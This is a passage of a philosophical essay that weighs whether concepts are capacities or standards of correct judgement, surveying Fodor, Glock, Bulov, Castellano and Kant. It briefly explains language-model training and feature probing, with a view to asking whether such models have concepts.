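# Concepts as standards of correct judgement or as capacities, and whether language models have them

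## What a concept is and what the two accounts disagree about

A concept is a component of thought. Believing that dogs bark, wondering whether the shape under the table is a dog and wishing that dogs lived longer are three different thoughts, but the concept DOG occurs in all of them. Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals. People use concepts to sort things into kinds, draw inferences, remember and learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) notes that little of this is disputed.

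Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing the concept DOG is. Some take it to be a standard that makes the judgement "that is a dog" right or wrong, whatever the person judging is inclined to say. A few of them add that such standards exist only where people can correct one another. Others think that talk about the concept DOG is talk about what people can do, such as tell dogs from other animals or work out that any dog must breathe. Language models now produce fluent text about dogs, and the two views give different reasons for granting or refusing them the concept.

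### DOG and its neighbours

The concept DOG is easily confused with several related things, including the word "dog". English speakers say "dog" and French speakers say "chien", but both words express the same concept. Nimtz and Langkau (2010) make this point in *Concepts in Philosophy* with "cat" and "chat". People disagree about whether a creature without words could have DOG, but that disagreement only makes sense if the concept and the word are different things.

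The concept of a dog is also different from the property of being a dog, which Rex would have even if nobody had ever thought about him. Concepts divide more finely than properties do. A student who reads in a zoology book that *Canis familiaris* descends from the wolf, but never realises that the book is about dogs, has two concepts for one kind of animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a test from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke: concepts C and D are distinct if and only if there are two complete thought contents that differ at most in having C in one or more places where the other has D, and one of the two could be informative while the other could not. The student would learn something from "Dogs are *Canis familiaris*" but nothing from "Dogs are dogs".

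A person also has beliefs about dogs. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, calls this stored information a conception and distinguishes it from the concept it goes with. A vet's conception of dogs includes their gestation period and the doses of a dozen drugs, while a child's may be mostly about the dog next door. Fodor, in *Having Concepts* (2004), argues against treating the concept and the conception as the same thing. If everything the vet believed about dogs were a condition for having her concept, nobody else would have it, since nobody else has exactly her beliefs. She and the child could never disagree about dogs, because they would be thinking about different things. She could not remember what she used to believe about dogs, because her concept would have changed with every new belief. Anyone who replies that only some beliefs count still has to say which ones, and Fodor says nobody has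 found a principled way to do that.

People can be badly wrong about something and still have the concept of it. Shea cites Tyler Burge's example of a patient who thinks that arthritis can occur in muscles. Arthritis is inflammation of the joints, so the patient is mistaken about arthritis, but he must already be thinking about arthritis to make that mistake.

Finally, the concept DOG is different from having DOG. A child who acquires the concept at the age of two does not bring it into existence. Bulov (2023), in *Metaphysics of concepts*, distinguishes the concept from its owner, from the occasions on which the owner exercises it (such as picking out the dog in a photograph), and from its vehicle, the physical machinery that makes the exercise possible, which in people is neural. According to Fodor, to have DOG is to be able to think about dogs as such. He needs "as such" because, if Granny's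 favourite animals happen to be dogs, a person can think about Granny's favourite animals without having DOG.

### Three answers to what concepts are

The most common view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations. On Fodor's version, we think in an internal system of symbols that works rather like a language, and the concept DOG is one of its word-like symbols. Michael Dummett objected that if we need to explain how the spoken word "dog" can be about dogs, we need to explain how a symbol in the head can be about them too.

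The second answer is that concepts are abilities. Anthony Kenny's *Concepts, Brains, and Behaviour* (2010) holds that they are a particular kind of human ability, and that anyone who has mastered a word for dogs in some language has the concept of a dog. Critics complain that this account doesn't describe the process of thinking. It also doesn't obviously explain how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts.

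The third answer is that concepts are abstract objects outside minds, a little like numbers. Its usual form comes from the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that an expression has a sense as well as a referent, and that the sense is a way of presenting the referent. This view allows for concepts that no human being will ever acquire. That is harder to allow for if concepts are mental representations, though defenders of the representation view say it is possible. Because abstract objects do not cause anything, it is difficult to explain how thinkers have access to them. Philosophers traditionally say that thinkers "grasp" concepts, but this is a metaphor, and no explanation of it is generally accepted.

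The three parties seem to disagree about more than how to use the word "concept". One could call representations "concepts-1", abilities "concepts-2" and senses "concepts-3", but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, the same move would dissolve any dispute, including the one about whether moral goodness depends only on consequences. This leaves room for combining positions. Margolis and Laurence (2007), in *The Ontology of Concepts*, argue that one could coherently take concepts to be mental representations and classify them by the abstract senses they express. They still reject this combination, for reasons to do with senses.

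This list does not include standards by name. A rule is closer to an abstract object than to anything in a head, but it need not have always existed. Glock (2009), in *Concepts*, counts both entities that exist by themselves and abstractions from what speakers do with their language as objective. A rule could be the second kind.

### What any account has to allow for

Two people can have the same concept, such as DOG. Frege used this against the idea that concepts are items in individual minds, and Glock restates his argument with two people, Anne and Sarah, who both believe that dogs bark. Any item in Anne's head is distinct from its counterpart in Sarah's, even if the two are exactly alike. Since Anne and Sarah share a single concept, it cannot be either item. Margolis and Laurence think this argument is confused. They argue that two minds can contain separate instances of one type of representation,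 just as two people can utter the same sentence although each makes her own noises. Glock replies that Anne and Sarah then share the type, which is abstract and in nobody's head, and that this is the conclusion Frege wanted. Glock has the stronger argument, but its conclusion is limited. He denies only that the particular representations are concepts, and grants that thinking might still consist in their occurrence.

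Concepts are also general. DOG applies to every dog, including those not yet born, and a person can use it to think that there are no dogs on the island. A list of familiar animals could not replace the concept in either case.

Concepts also combine. Gareth Evans's generality constraint requires that anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G" and "b is F". Someone who can think that Rex is a dog and that Tom is hungry can also think that Rex is hungry and that Tom is a dog. Combining concepts in this way produces far too many thoughts for anyone to have learnt them one at a time. Margolis and Laurence repeat a calculation by the psychologist George Miller that if a speaker building a twenty-word sentence has on average ten words to choose from at each step, there are 10<sup>20</sup> such sentences, about a billion for every neuron in a human brain.

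Finally, people can misapply concepts. A walker who sees a fox at dusk and thinks "dog" is wrong, because the animal must be a dog for the concept to apply correctly. This requirement is the concept's correctness condition. An animal's appearance does not settle whether it is a dog. When psychologists ask about a dog that a surgeon has altered to look like a raccoon, most adults, and even children, say it is still a dog.

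This last demand is harder to meet than it looks. The walker has a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain conditions, that covers both dogs and foxes at dusk. We therefore need a reason to say that she has misapplied DOG rather than correctly applied a broader concept, DOG-OR-FOX-AT-DUSK. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) raises the same difficulty about a frog whose brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the frog's brain state represents whatever triggers it, then it represents flies-or-bees and is never wrong, and a state that can never be wrong does not represent anything in the sense that interests philosophers.

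### Capacities, standards and communities

In an interview in the magazine *The Philosopher*, Morgan and Wolfendale describe the main disagreement as whether concepts perform cognitive work or are the standards for judging it. Peter Wolfendale, the philosopher of the pair, points out that we ordinarily speak of concepts in both ways. We can say that Timmy "has" the concept of differentiation, as if it were in his head, or that he has a good or poor "grip" on it, as if it were outside him.

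The capacity account is the view that concepts are capacities, or that having a concept is just having certain capacities. For DOG, Bulov lists the abilities to distinguish dogs from other things, to use the word "dog", to compare and combine an image of a dog with other images, to combine the word with other words, and to see how DOG relates to concepts such as PUPPY and HOUND. He adds a managing ability that coordinates the rest. In his example, someone has the concept without the two abilities that involve words. Bulov also follows Peter van Inwagen in reserving "ability" for agents, so that penicillin has the power, but not the ability, to kill bacteria. Anyone who accepts this restriction must decide whether a machine is an agent before crediting it with any concept. If "capacity" is used more broadly, the question of agency can be left open.

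On the standard account, concepts are rules or norms that fix which judgements are correct. The concept DOG requires people to apply it to dogs and not to foxes, and not to deny that Rex is an animal once they have judged him a dog. What Anne tends to do is evidence of how well she has mastered the rule, but her tendencies are not the rule itself. Similarly, the rule in chess is that the bishop moves diagonally, even if both players in a game keep moving it some other way.

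The community account makes a stronger claim. It says that such standards exist only where people can correct one another, so a creature that had always been alone would have no concepts, however well it sorted dogs from foxes. Donald Davidson held a view of this kind; Fodor quotes him as writing that "The possibility of thought comes with company". Fodor finds this incredible. He says that whether a mountain exists doesn't depend on an interpreter, and he sees no reason why a thought should be different. Many who think of concepts as standards would also not go as far as Davidson. A follower of Plato can hold that the standard for DOG doesn't depend on any community. Even Wolfendale, who holds that a speaker's use of "tiger" or "black hole" is accountable to the linguistic community, adds that the community's own practice can be wrong, for example if physicists led everyone to reason badly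 about black holes.

Much of the disagreement between the capacity and standard accounts comes from confusing the question of what a concept is with the question of what a thinker must be like to have one. An answer to the first does not settle the second. Glock (2020), in *Concepts and experience*, takes concepts to be rules but explains them through capacities for classification and reasoning. Fodor takes concepts to be representations, but he also describes having the concept of a dog as being able to think about dogs as such, an ability he denies is just sorting and inferring. So almost everyone appeals to capacities somewhere. The remaining dispute is whether sorting, inferring and combining are enough for having a concept, or whether a thinker must also be answerable to a standard, and perhaps to other people.

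### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, which is to say layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. It operates on tokens, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its basic task is to give the probability of each possible next token after the ones so far:

P(token<sub>i</sub> | token<sub>1</sub>, token<sub>2</sub>, …, token<sub>i−1</sub>)

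After "The dog buried its", a good model gives "bone" a high probability. In training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with what came next in a text and adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error. It repeats this across a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. To write, the model predicts a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and starts again with the longer sequence.

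This stage, pretraining, produces a system that continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further, first on examples of prompts with good responses and then with feedback. People rank the model's responses, and training adjusts the weights to make responses like the preferred ones more likely. Some of the feedback is automatic. A program can check whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct, and another model can grade responses.

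Inside the network, each token becomes a long list of numbers, which every layer revises using the surrounding tokens. Researchers search this activity for features. A feature is a direction in the activity, roughly a particular blend of those numbers, that responds to one thing or property and affects the output. Millière and Buckner use grammatical number to explain how to test for a feature. Researchers first train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They then remove that information and see whether the model starts producing verbs that do not agree with their subjects. A feature for dogs would have to pass similar tests, responding to "spaniel" as well as "dog" and changing what the model writes when researchers suppress it. Even then, on Millière and Buckner's view, it would remain open whether the feature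 could misrepresent dogs, because the tests do not establish what the feature has the function of representing.

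## Concepts as capacities

Parents judge that a child has the concept of a dog by what she can now do. She points at dogs and not at cats, and she isn't surprised when a new dog barks. The capacity account identifies the concept with these abilities, rather than with an inner picture or symbol behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the view's appeal mainly to a doubt about mental representations that goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein and underlies Dummett's objection to symbols in the head.

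### Recognition, judgement and the vehicle

H. H. Price, in *Thinking and Experience* (1953), began with recognition. He held that a person shows she has the concept of a dog when she recognises a dog in front of her, and also when she thinks about absent dogs with the help of words or images. Philosophers had looked for concepts among the things a mind can inspect, but Price argued that concepts are not among them.

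In *Mental Acts* (1957), Peter Geach held that concepts are capacities people exercise in judging. Someone who judges that there is no dog in the kitchen exercises several at once. Mastering a word is enough for having the concept but isn't necessary, since a man who has lost his speech but can still play chess keeps the concepts that the game involves. Geach did not think recognition could be the model for all concepts, and NOT and OR are hard to fit to it. No one can see or hear an instance of OR in the way that they can see Rex, an instance of DOG, yet people have the concept because they can make judgements with "or" in them. He also did not credit animals with concepts just because they had learnt to tell shapes apart. More thinkers count as having concepts on Price's starting point than on Geach's, and philosophers who hold the capacity account still disagree about how much a thinker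 must be able to do to have a concept.

Anthony Kenny distinguished an ability from its exercise and its vehicle, and Bulov applies this distinction to concepts. Kenny's example is whisky, which has the power to intoxicate. The power is exercised when somebody gets drunk, and its vehicle is the alcohol. An unopened bottle still has the power, and a chemist who isolates the alcohol has found what gives whisky its power, not the power itself. Similarly, a vet who is asleep still has the concept DOG, so the concept isn't her behaviour. Different vehicles can support the same power, as a pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time, so the account so far doesn't require a thinker to have a brain.

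### Abilities, powers and possibilities

The word "can" has several meanings, and only some of them concern abilities. In a passage that Bulov quotes, Peter van Inwagen imagines that he is locked in a room and that physical law does not determine whether the lock will open. It is therefore possible that he will leave, but he is not able to leave in any sense that matters. Much the same is true of a person who guesses "dog" and happens to be right.

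Causal powers are different again. A hydrogen bomb can destroy a city, a computer can perform a thousand calculations a second, and hydrochloric acid can act on zinc. Van Inwagen remarks that we use the vocabulary of agency for these cases, although an agent's power to act is very different. Bulov himself infers from these examples that only agents have abilities, but this settles less than it seems to, since he says little about what an agent is beyond calling it an autonomous object.

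The hardest distinction to draw is between an ability and a disposition. Castellano (2018), in *Concepts: Neither Representations nor Abilities but Rules*, compares an expert who has learnt to pick out rotten fruit with a machine built to detect it. Both sort the fruit in the same way. Castellano holds that the machine merely reacts as it was designed to, whereas the expert has learnt to do something that she can do correctly or incorrectly. She aims to pick out the rotten fruit, and the concept ROTTEN determines what counts as success. He concludes that if an ability is a disposition guided by a concept, the capacity account is circular, because it explains concepts in terms of abilities.

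A defender can reply that the expert has more capacities than the machine. She can leave a rotten pear where it is if the grower asks her to, notice that she has misjudged one, and work out that the pears beside it will go bad next. If the machine gained these capacities one at a time, the contrast between them would begin to fade. It is less clear that the contrast would disappear, because noticing a misjudgement already assumes a difference between judging rightly and judging as one is inclined to. Saul Kripke argues that dispositions cannot account for that difference.

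### Which capacities

Everyone agrees that having the concept of a dog requires the ability to tell dogs from other things, and likewise for at least the other concepts of things that people can perceive. But this ability is not enough. Castellano describes a cat trained to hold up a sign with the word "dog" when, and only when, it meets a dog. A bystander can learn from the sign that there is a dog nearby, but it doesn't follow that the cat thinks so, any more than a tree thinks about its age because its rings show it.

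If the cat also expected the animal to breathe, to run and perhaps to chase it, we would be more willing to say that the cat was thinking about a dog. Expectations like these involve the capacity for inference. Someone who has the concept DOG can infer from "that's a dog" that it's an animal and that it isn't a fox. Castellano mentions Robert Brandom and John McDowell, who also require a thinker to respond to reasons as reasons and to use its responses in linguistic reasoning, which rules out every creature without language.

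Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that having a concept involves being able to recombine it with others, a requirement he called the generality constraint. His argument is about abilities. Someone who thinks that John is happy, and on another occasion that Harry is happy, exercises the same ability both times, and having that ability is having the concept of happiness. If he could exercise it only on John, he would have at most a fixed response to John. Suppose that a person can think about ten individuals and can think of things as having any of ten properties. These twenty abilities let her think a hundred thoughts, and learning of an eleventh individual immediately gives her ten more. A creature that had learnt a hundred responses separately would have to be taught any new responses to the eleventh individual. Evans made an exception for combinations that don't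 fit together, such as the thought that the number seven is hungry.

Elisabeth Camp, in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), adds that a thinker has concepts only if it can entertain many of the thoughts its abilities let it build, even when what those thoughts represent is not in front of it. An animal might think "dog at the gate" only when it sees a dog at the gate, and "cat on the wall" only when it sees a cat on the wall. It has the parts for "dog on the wall", but it will never put them together unless it sees a dog there. It can't wonder whether a dog might climb up, or prepare for it. Camp takes her condition to be sufficient as well as necessary, so on her view a creature with no language has concepts if it can, for example, work out how to reach food that is out of sight.

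Camp's condition and the generality constraint support each other. If a thinker depends on its surroundings to trigger each thought, it will in practice think only the combinations its surroundings supply, and an observer could not tell whether it was combining anything.

### Bulov's list and the tomtits

Most of these capacities appear in Bulov's list for DOG. Using the concept when no dog is present is not listed separately, though a person who combines an image of a dog with other images is presumably doing this. Bulov, like Camp, can allow for a thinker without language, because the abilities that involve words are optional.

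Bulov's version is unusual because it includes a further ability that manages the others. He borrows a comparison with chess from Geach. A player has many small abilities, each to make the right move from some position, and the ability to play chess brings them together. As evidence for this managing ability, Bulov cites an experiment in which people named pictures and categorised words faster and more accurately when the picture and the word belonged to the same category. Later work suggests that the advantage is larger for a single concept than for two related ones, provided that the first item lasts long enough. Bulov rejects the explanation that the abilities are connected because they share a perceptual image. Gold and pyrite look alike, but people have separate concepts of them, and people have a concept of the square root of two although it doesn't look like anything.

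This is weak evidence for a manager. Experience might have linked the abilities directly, so that they speed one another up without one. The observation behind the argument is more convincing than the conclusion, though. If a child learnt to sort dogs by sight and separately learnt to recite facts about "dogs", and nothing she learnt in one exercise ever affected the other, it would be odd to say that she had one concept. To have one concept, she needs the abilities to work together, however her brain arranges it.

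Bulov uses another case to show that being able to talk about something is not enough for having the concept of it. A woman chatting with her friends about favourite animals says she adores tomtits, especially their black heads and the yellow bands across their breasts. She never says anything else about them. Tomtits do generally look like that, and her friends notice nothing wrong. But she thinks tomtits are mammals. Bulov concludes that she lacks the concept TOMTIT, because she cannot categorise tomtits adequately.

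Bulov's verdict is too quick. Burge's arthritis patient makes a comparable mistake and still has the concept of arthritis. By the same reasoning, the woman can be wrong about tomtits only because she has them in mind. The story also doesn't establish that she would fail to recognise one. She might pick out every tomtit on the bird table and still put them all in the wrong class, as people once did with whales. Bulov's own article wrongly describes imaginary numbers as real numbers, presumably by a slip, and nobody would conclude from this that he lacks the concept.

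Elsewhere in the same article, Bulov says that concepts come in degrees, because a person can acquire some of the abilities and not others. Someone may know the word "Parus" and know that it names a bird with a black head, yet be unable to tell it from other black-headed birds. This is a better way to describe the woman with the tomtits, who also has part of the concept. Her case shows that a few fluent remarks on a narrow topic are weak evidence for the rest of the abilities. Her friends would need to ask only one more question to find out that she lacks some of them. Bulov admits that how many abilities are enough remains open and may vary with the kind of concept.

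### Fodor's objections

Fodor thinks it is backwards to claim that having a concept consists, at least in part, in being able to sort the things it applies to and draw some of the inferences it supports. One objection, which came up earlier with the vet and the child, is that if only some inferences count, somebody has to say which. Fodor adds that any answer would require a distinction between inferences that hold because of the concept and those that hold because of the facts, and he doesn't believe there is one.

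Another objection, from Fodor, is that abilities to sort things don't combine in the way that concepts do. No one can sort every dog from every other thing, since some dogs are too far away, some died long ago without trace, and some might look just like cats. So we can require at most that people recognise good examples in good conditions. But the good examples and conditions for two concepts may not be good ones for their combination. Fodor's example is a night-flying bluebird. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight and night-fliers at night, and the best way to find this bird might be by a song that only it sings. A person could be expert at recognising blue things and night-fliers but hopeless at recognising night-flying bluebirds. Yet anyone who has the simpler concepts can think about the bird. Fodor concludes that being able to sort things is no part of having any of these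 concepts.

Recanati points out in *The Fodorian fallacy* that this kind of argument assumes a property is essential to a concept only if it composes. A property composes when a concept has it if and only if the complex concepts containing that concept have it too. The principle looks too strong. A capacity theorist can say that having BLUE requires being able to recognise blue things, while having NIGHT-FLYING BLUEBIRD requires only having its parts and knowing how to combine them. Bulov gives a similar answer, suggesting that people merge the abilities that belong to each concept, dropping some and adding others as the context requires. When someone calls a lawyer a shark, for example, listeners apply the shark's viciousness to the lawyer and ignore its fins. That describes how people interpret a phrase, but it doesn't answer Fodor's question of why anyone who has the component concepts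 can nearly always grasp the complex one. To answer it, a capacity theorist has to count the ability to combine concepts as a separate capacity.

Fodor spends the most time on his newest objection, which is that the account is circular. His argument in the case of sorting is as follows.

1. To have DOG, a thinker must be able to sort dogs from other things.
2. The resulting piles don't settle which concept the thinker used. If dogs and only dogs barked, someone with BARKER but without DOG could make the same piles as someone with DOG.
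3. It helps to ask how each person would sort a dog that never barked. But some concepts apply to the same things in every possible situation. All possible triangles are closed figures with three sides, and the reverse is also true, yet a person can have TRIANGLE without having TRILATERAL.
4. So a person's sorting shows that she has DOG only if she sorts the animals as dogs.
5. Nobody can sort things as dogs without already having DOG.

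The sorting requirement therefore presupposes the concept it was supposed to explain. In *Remarks on Fodor on "Having Concepts"* (2004), Daniel Weiskopf and William Bechtel deny that there is a circle here or in Fodor's parallel argument about inference. Erenfryd (2021), in *Pragmatismo de conceptos y circularidad*, points out that the argument treats sorting as if it had to identify the concept by itself. A capacity theorist need only say that sorting is necessary, and can then use inference to distinguish concepts that sorting cannot. Someone who has TRIANGLE but not TRILATERAL infers "three angles" directly from "triangle" and may have to count before she says anything about sides.

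The fifth step is also flawed. Nobody sorts things as dogs without having the concept DOG, just as nobody swims competently without being able to swim. The circle would be vicious if a child had to possess the concept before acquiring the ability, but on the capacity account they are the same thing, so she acquires both at once.

*Fodor's Ingratitude and Change of Heart?*, a reply by Georges Rey (2004), argues that the objection also applies to Fodor's own theory. In that theory, a mental symbol means *dog* because dogs reliably cause it to occur. But whatever triangles reliably cause, closed three-sided figures reliably cause too. Fodor can answer that the two symbols differ in other respects, such as their parts, but then he needs something besides the link to the world to tell the concepts apart, which is all the capacity theorist was asking for.

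Fodor anticipates the appeal to inference and argues against it using the concept AND, which ought to be the easiest case. The rules for AND let us infer p from "p and q", q from "p and q", and "p and q" from p together with q. Peacocke proposed that to have the concept is to find these steps compelling because of their form. Fodor replies that accepting the steps isn't enough, because a reflex or a strange disease could make somebody accept them. She must accept them because she understands the premises and sees that the conclusion follows, but to understand "p and q" is to have AND already. Appealing to form doesn't solve this problem, because logical form already treats "and" as expressing conjunction, and grammatical shape alone doesn't make the inference valid.

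Erenfryd answers by describing how a child learns. At first the child only makes sounds. Other people correct her until she produces the right sounds in the right circumstances and moves from one to another as they do. By then she can offer one as a reason for another. She comes to understand the premises, the conclusion and the step between them together, without having to consult the rule at any stage. Rey instead appeals to functional definitions, which pick out a state by what leads to it and what it leads to. For AND, accepting p and accepting q produce the state, and the state produces acceptance of each. An engineer can build a circuit with that pattern without putting a sentence containing "and" inside it.

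Both replies avoid the circle, but Rey's pattern may be too weak a requirement unless the state must also be connected with the rest of what the thinker does, since Fodor's reflex could have the pattern too. Erenfryd's child does have those connections, but he describes her as following norms and learning from other people's corrections. His account is still a capacity account if the corrections are only how she happened to learn, but if they are part of what makes her moves right or wrong, he is treating concepts as standards of correct judgement.

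McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, objects that Fodor's own definition of having the concept DOG, being able to think about dogs as such, is either insufficient or circular. The objection is understandable, since thinking about dogs "as such" seems to mean thinking about them by means of DOG. Prinz and Clark, in *Putting Concepts to Work*, object that Fodor makes thinking prior to doing, which allows for a thinker that never acts. They argue that evolved creatures are not like that and that the contents of their thoughts depend on the actions those thoughts support. This doesn't rule out a thinker of some other kind that never acts.

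Fodor's arguments damage a capacity account that defines DOG by a single kind of behaviour, described without using concepts. They do much less damage to an account that requires several connected capacities without reducing them to anything simpler. Glock could still be right that concepts are not abilities at all, because his objection concerns what a concept is, not what a thinker must be able to do to have one.

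### Tests for a candidate thinker

The account gives six tests for the concept DOG. None of them includes a requirement about what the thinker is made of. They test capacities, so one lucky success or one failure in poor conditions such as fog proves little.

1. It tells dogs from other animals in reasonable conditions, including dogs of breeds that it has not met before.
2. It goes on doing so when the usual signs mislead, as with a dog that never barks or a dog that a surgeon has made to look like a raccoon.
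3. It draws inferences from something's being a dog, and sees what being a dog rules out.
4. It combines DOG with its other concepts, in combinations that nobody has taught it.
5. It can think about dogs when none is present and nothing has just prompted the thought, for example in making a plan.
6. What it learns about dogs in one task makes a difference to how it performs in the others.

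## Concepts as rules or standards

On the view that concepts are standards, a walker who sees a fox at dusk and judges that it is a dog is wrong because the concept DOG is a rule for judging and her judgement breaks it. A capacity theorist could list everything she is able to do without explaining why her judgement was wrong.

Immanuel Kant gave this view its classic form. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he wrote that the concept of a dog signifies a rule by which the imagination can trace the shape of a four-footed animal in general, without being tied to any one shape that experience has supplied. This can't be the whole rule for DOG, since cats also have four feet. Colours, outlines and sounds reach a person's senses piecemeal, and she has to put them together to perceive one animal. In *Seizing the World*, Hommen (2023) describes Kant's concepts as rules for sorting and structuring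 perceptions in this way.

Hannah Ginsborg, who defends a Kantian view of concepts, illustrates it with a person and a cat who both see the dog Lassie. The cat may react to Lassie as it reacts to every other dog, while the person can see her as a dog. For a Kantian, this means the person groups Lassie with other dogs under a rule, which makes the grouping right or wrong, and has some awareness of this. If the cat runs up a tree to escape a fox, as it would to escape a dog, it hasn't misjudged anything.

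### Rules, laws and functions

Hommen explains rules by contrasting them with laws of nature. A thing either falls under a law of nature or doesn't, but someone can follow a rule correctly, follow it incorrectly or not follow it at all. A chess player who absent-mindedly moves her bishop like a rook is still playing chess and has made an illegal move, whereas a toddler who pushes the bishop across the board isn't playing chess. Hommen contrasts this with a struck match that fails to light because it is wet. The match is an exception under the law that a struck match lights unless it is wet, but an ordinary case under the law that a struck match doesn't light unless it is dry. We have no reason to assess it by one law rather than the other.

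Hommen argues that people differ from thermometers because they accept the rules they follow. He takes from Kant the idea that accepting a rule involves understanding it and intending to act on that understanding. A chess player has accepted the rules of chess, so it is fair to judge her by them. On Hommen's view, a thermometer has no concept of temperature, however reliable its readings, because it hasn't accepted any rules.

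Ginsborg distinguishes a strong claim, that concepts are norms, from a weak one, that norms govern their application. Even someone who agrees with Fodor that DOG is a symbol in the head can easily accept the weak claim. People ought to believe what is true, so the walker ought not to believe that the fox is a dog. This norm applies to belief in general and would hold whatever concepts turned out to be. Ginsborg similarly argues against Robert Brandom that the norms he finds in concepts belong to belief or assertion. Defending the strong claim requires finding a norm that belongs to DOG itself.

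Frege held that a concept is a function from objects to truth values. DOG, for example, maps Rex to true and the fox to false. Hommen and Castellano both count him among the philosophers who took concepts to be rules for this reason, but a function doesn't determine what anyone ought to do. Somebody who writes that 3<sup>2</sup> is 6 has broken a rule about calculating, not the squaring function. Similarly, Frege's functions settle only which judgements are true. To conclude anything about what the walker ought to judge, we need to add that people ought to judge truly, and that gives us only the weak claim.

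### Glock against abilities

Hans-Johann Glock argued for some years that concepts are rules or principles rather than abilities. He relies partly on Frege's argument that two people, say Anne and Sarah, can share the concept DOG, so it can't be an item in either of their minds. Glock adds that historians and political theorists would have little to say about concepts if people couldn't share them. They ask whether two traditions share the concept of freedom of speech, or how the Greek concept of *eudaimonia* compares with our concept of happiness. But Frege's argument doesn't count against the ability view, because two people can also share an ability, as Anne and Sarah do if both can swim. Glock therefore needs a different argument against that view.

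Glock has three further arguments. One, which Bulov quotes from *Concepts, Abilities, and Propositions* (2010), is about instances. A concept has an extension, the set of things that fall under it, and an intension, the features that qualify them to do so, but an ability has neither. Rex is an instance of DOG, but he isn't an instance of Anne's ability to recognise dogs. If that ability has instances at all, they are occasions when she uses it, such as when she picks Rex out in the park.

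Another argument is that a definition of DOG gives the conditions for being a dog, whereas a definition of Anne's ability to recognise dogs would give the conditions for having that ability. The last argument is about propositions, the things people believe or deny. When Anne believes that dogs bark, the concept DOG is supposed to be a component of what she believes. Her ability to recognise dogs is not a component, because her belief is about dogs and not about her abilities.

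Bulov replies that extension and intension belong to logic and may be no more than useful fictions in psychology. For psychologists who still want them, he offers substitutes. The extension of PAPAYA for some person would be the fruits that she can detect, classify and associate with the word "papaya", and its intension would be the way she detects them, by colour, shape and smell. These substitutes are inadequate because they don't allow for some mistakes. If a shopper regularly takes a certain kind of melon for a papaya, she associates that melon with the word, so it would fall in the extension and she would never be mistaken about it. Bulov could restrict the extension to fruits that she classifies correctly. That would exclude the melon, but it relies on the idea of correctness, which the standard account claims to explain.

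Glock's arguments also raise problems for his own proposal. Rex is no more an instance of a rule than he is of an ability, and what Anne believes when she believes that dogs bark doesn't seem to contain an instruction about how to judge. Glock saw the second difficulty himself. He considered identifying concepts with abilities, with rules and with ways of thinking, and found that each made it hard to explain how concepts could be components of propositions. He suggested giving up the picture of propositions as walls and concepts as their bricks. A concept might be involved in a judgement without being part of it. But if so, someone who thinks that concepts are abilities can give the same reply.

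Katia Saporiti disputes much of this case in *In Search of Concepts* (2010), published in the same journal issue. She criticises Glock's distinction between sorting and classifying, his objections to the ability view and his claim that thoughts and concepts are the content of thinking. She recommends a deflationary approach to concepts and doubts that thoughts have a structure independent of language. A deflationist thinks there is less to find out than the question "What are concepts?" suggests. Once we have explained what it is for Anne to have the concept DOG and to share it with Sarah, there may be no further object to describe.

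Saporiti's doubt about structure bears on the argument from propositions. If the thought that dogs bark has parts only because the sentence "Dogs bark" has them, then we can't object to treating concepts as abilities on the grounds that abilities can't be parts of thoughts. But even on this deflationary view, the walker has made a mistake, and we still need to explain what makes it one.

In 2020, Glock still described concepts as rules that guide how people apply their capacities. In *Wittgenstein on Concepts*, Glock (2024) rejects both the proposal that concepts are abilities and Wittgenstein's suggestion that they are techniques or rules. He still holds that having a concept is a special kind of ability, and that philosophers should begin there. To tell one concept from two, he combines Frege's idea of cognitive equivalence, which is close to Peacocke's test of whether a statement could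 be informative, with Wittgenstein's idea that explanations of a word determine its meaning. On this approach, DOG and *CANIS FAMILIARIS* are different concepts for the zoology student, and we can establish this without first settling what sort of object either of them is.

### A parrot, a cat and the ability to sort

Brandom's best-known example of discrimination without concepts is a parrot that has learnt to say "red" whenever someone shows it a red thing. Its reports may be as accurate as a person's, but it doesn't treat the thing as coloured or "red" as ruling out "green". In *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, Brandom distinguishes labelling, which is all the parrot does, from describing. Describing something as red also commits the speaker to what follows from its being red.

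Castellano uses a similar example, the trained cat with the "dog" sign, against a different target, the theory that a mental symbol means *dog* because dogs reliably cause it. Dogs reliably cause something inside the cat, so the theory implies that the cat represents dogs as such. Castellano thinks it doesn't, because it has no grasp of anything general. A person who thinks of two animals, Robert and Lucas, as dogs takes them to belong to one kind. The cat responds to both in the same way, but this gives us no reason to think that it takes them to have anything in common.

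A capacity theorist can accept both verdicts. The parrot and the cat each have one trained response, and they would fail the tests of inference, combination and thinking about absent dogs that the last section ended with for DOG. So neither example favours rules over capacities.

Castellano argues that abilities presuppose concepts, and he states the argument most exactly for the concept RED. A creature with a disposition to discriminate red things tends to collect things that fall under RED, while a person with the ability to sort red things tends to collect them *because* they fall under RED. If the person didn't collect them for that reason, Castellano says, the ability would be a mere disposition.

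The phrase "because they fall under RED" can be read in two ways. It may mean that the redness of the things explains why the sorter picks them out. A machine with a colour sensor passes that test, since it picks out tomatoes because they are red and would leave them if they were green. Or it may mean that the sorter grasps that the things fall under RED and acts on that. The machine then fails, as Castellano wants, but we still need an account of what grasping this involves, and the account would be circular if it assumed that the sorter already has the concept RED. Castellano recognises this problem and spends much of the rest of his paper on it.

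### How anyone could grasp a rule

Suppose that having the concept DOG is following the rule of judging something a dog if and only if it is a dog. Acting in line with the rule isn't enough, because the trained cat does that with its sign. A person follows the rule only if she judges as she does because of it. It seems that she must then understand the rule, which requires being able to think about dogs. So she needs the concept DOG before she can acquire it. If the rule is restated in other terms, such as "domestic descendants of wolves", she needs the concepts WOLF and DESCENDANT first, and the same question arises about each.

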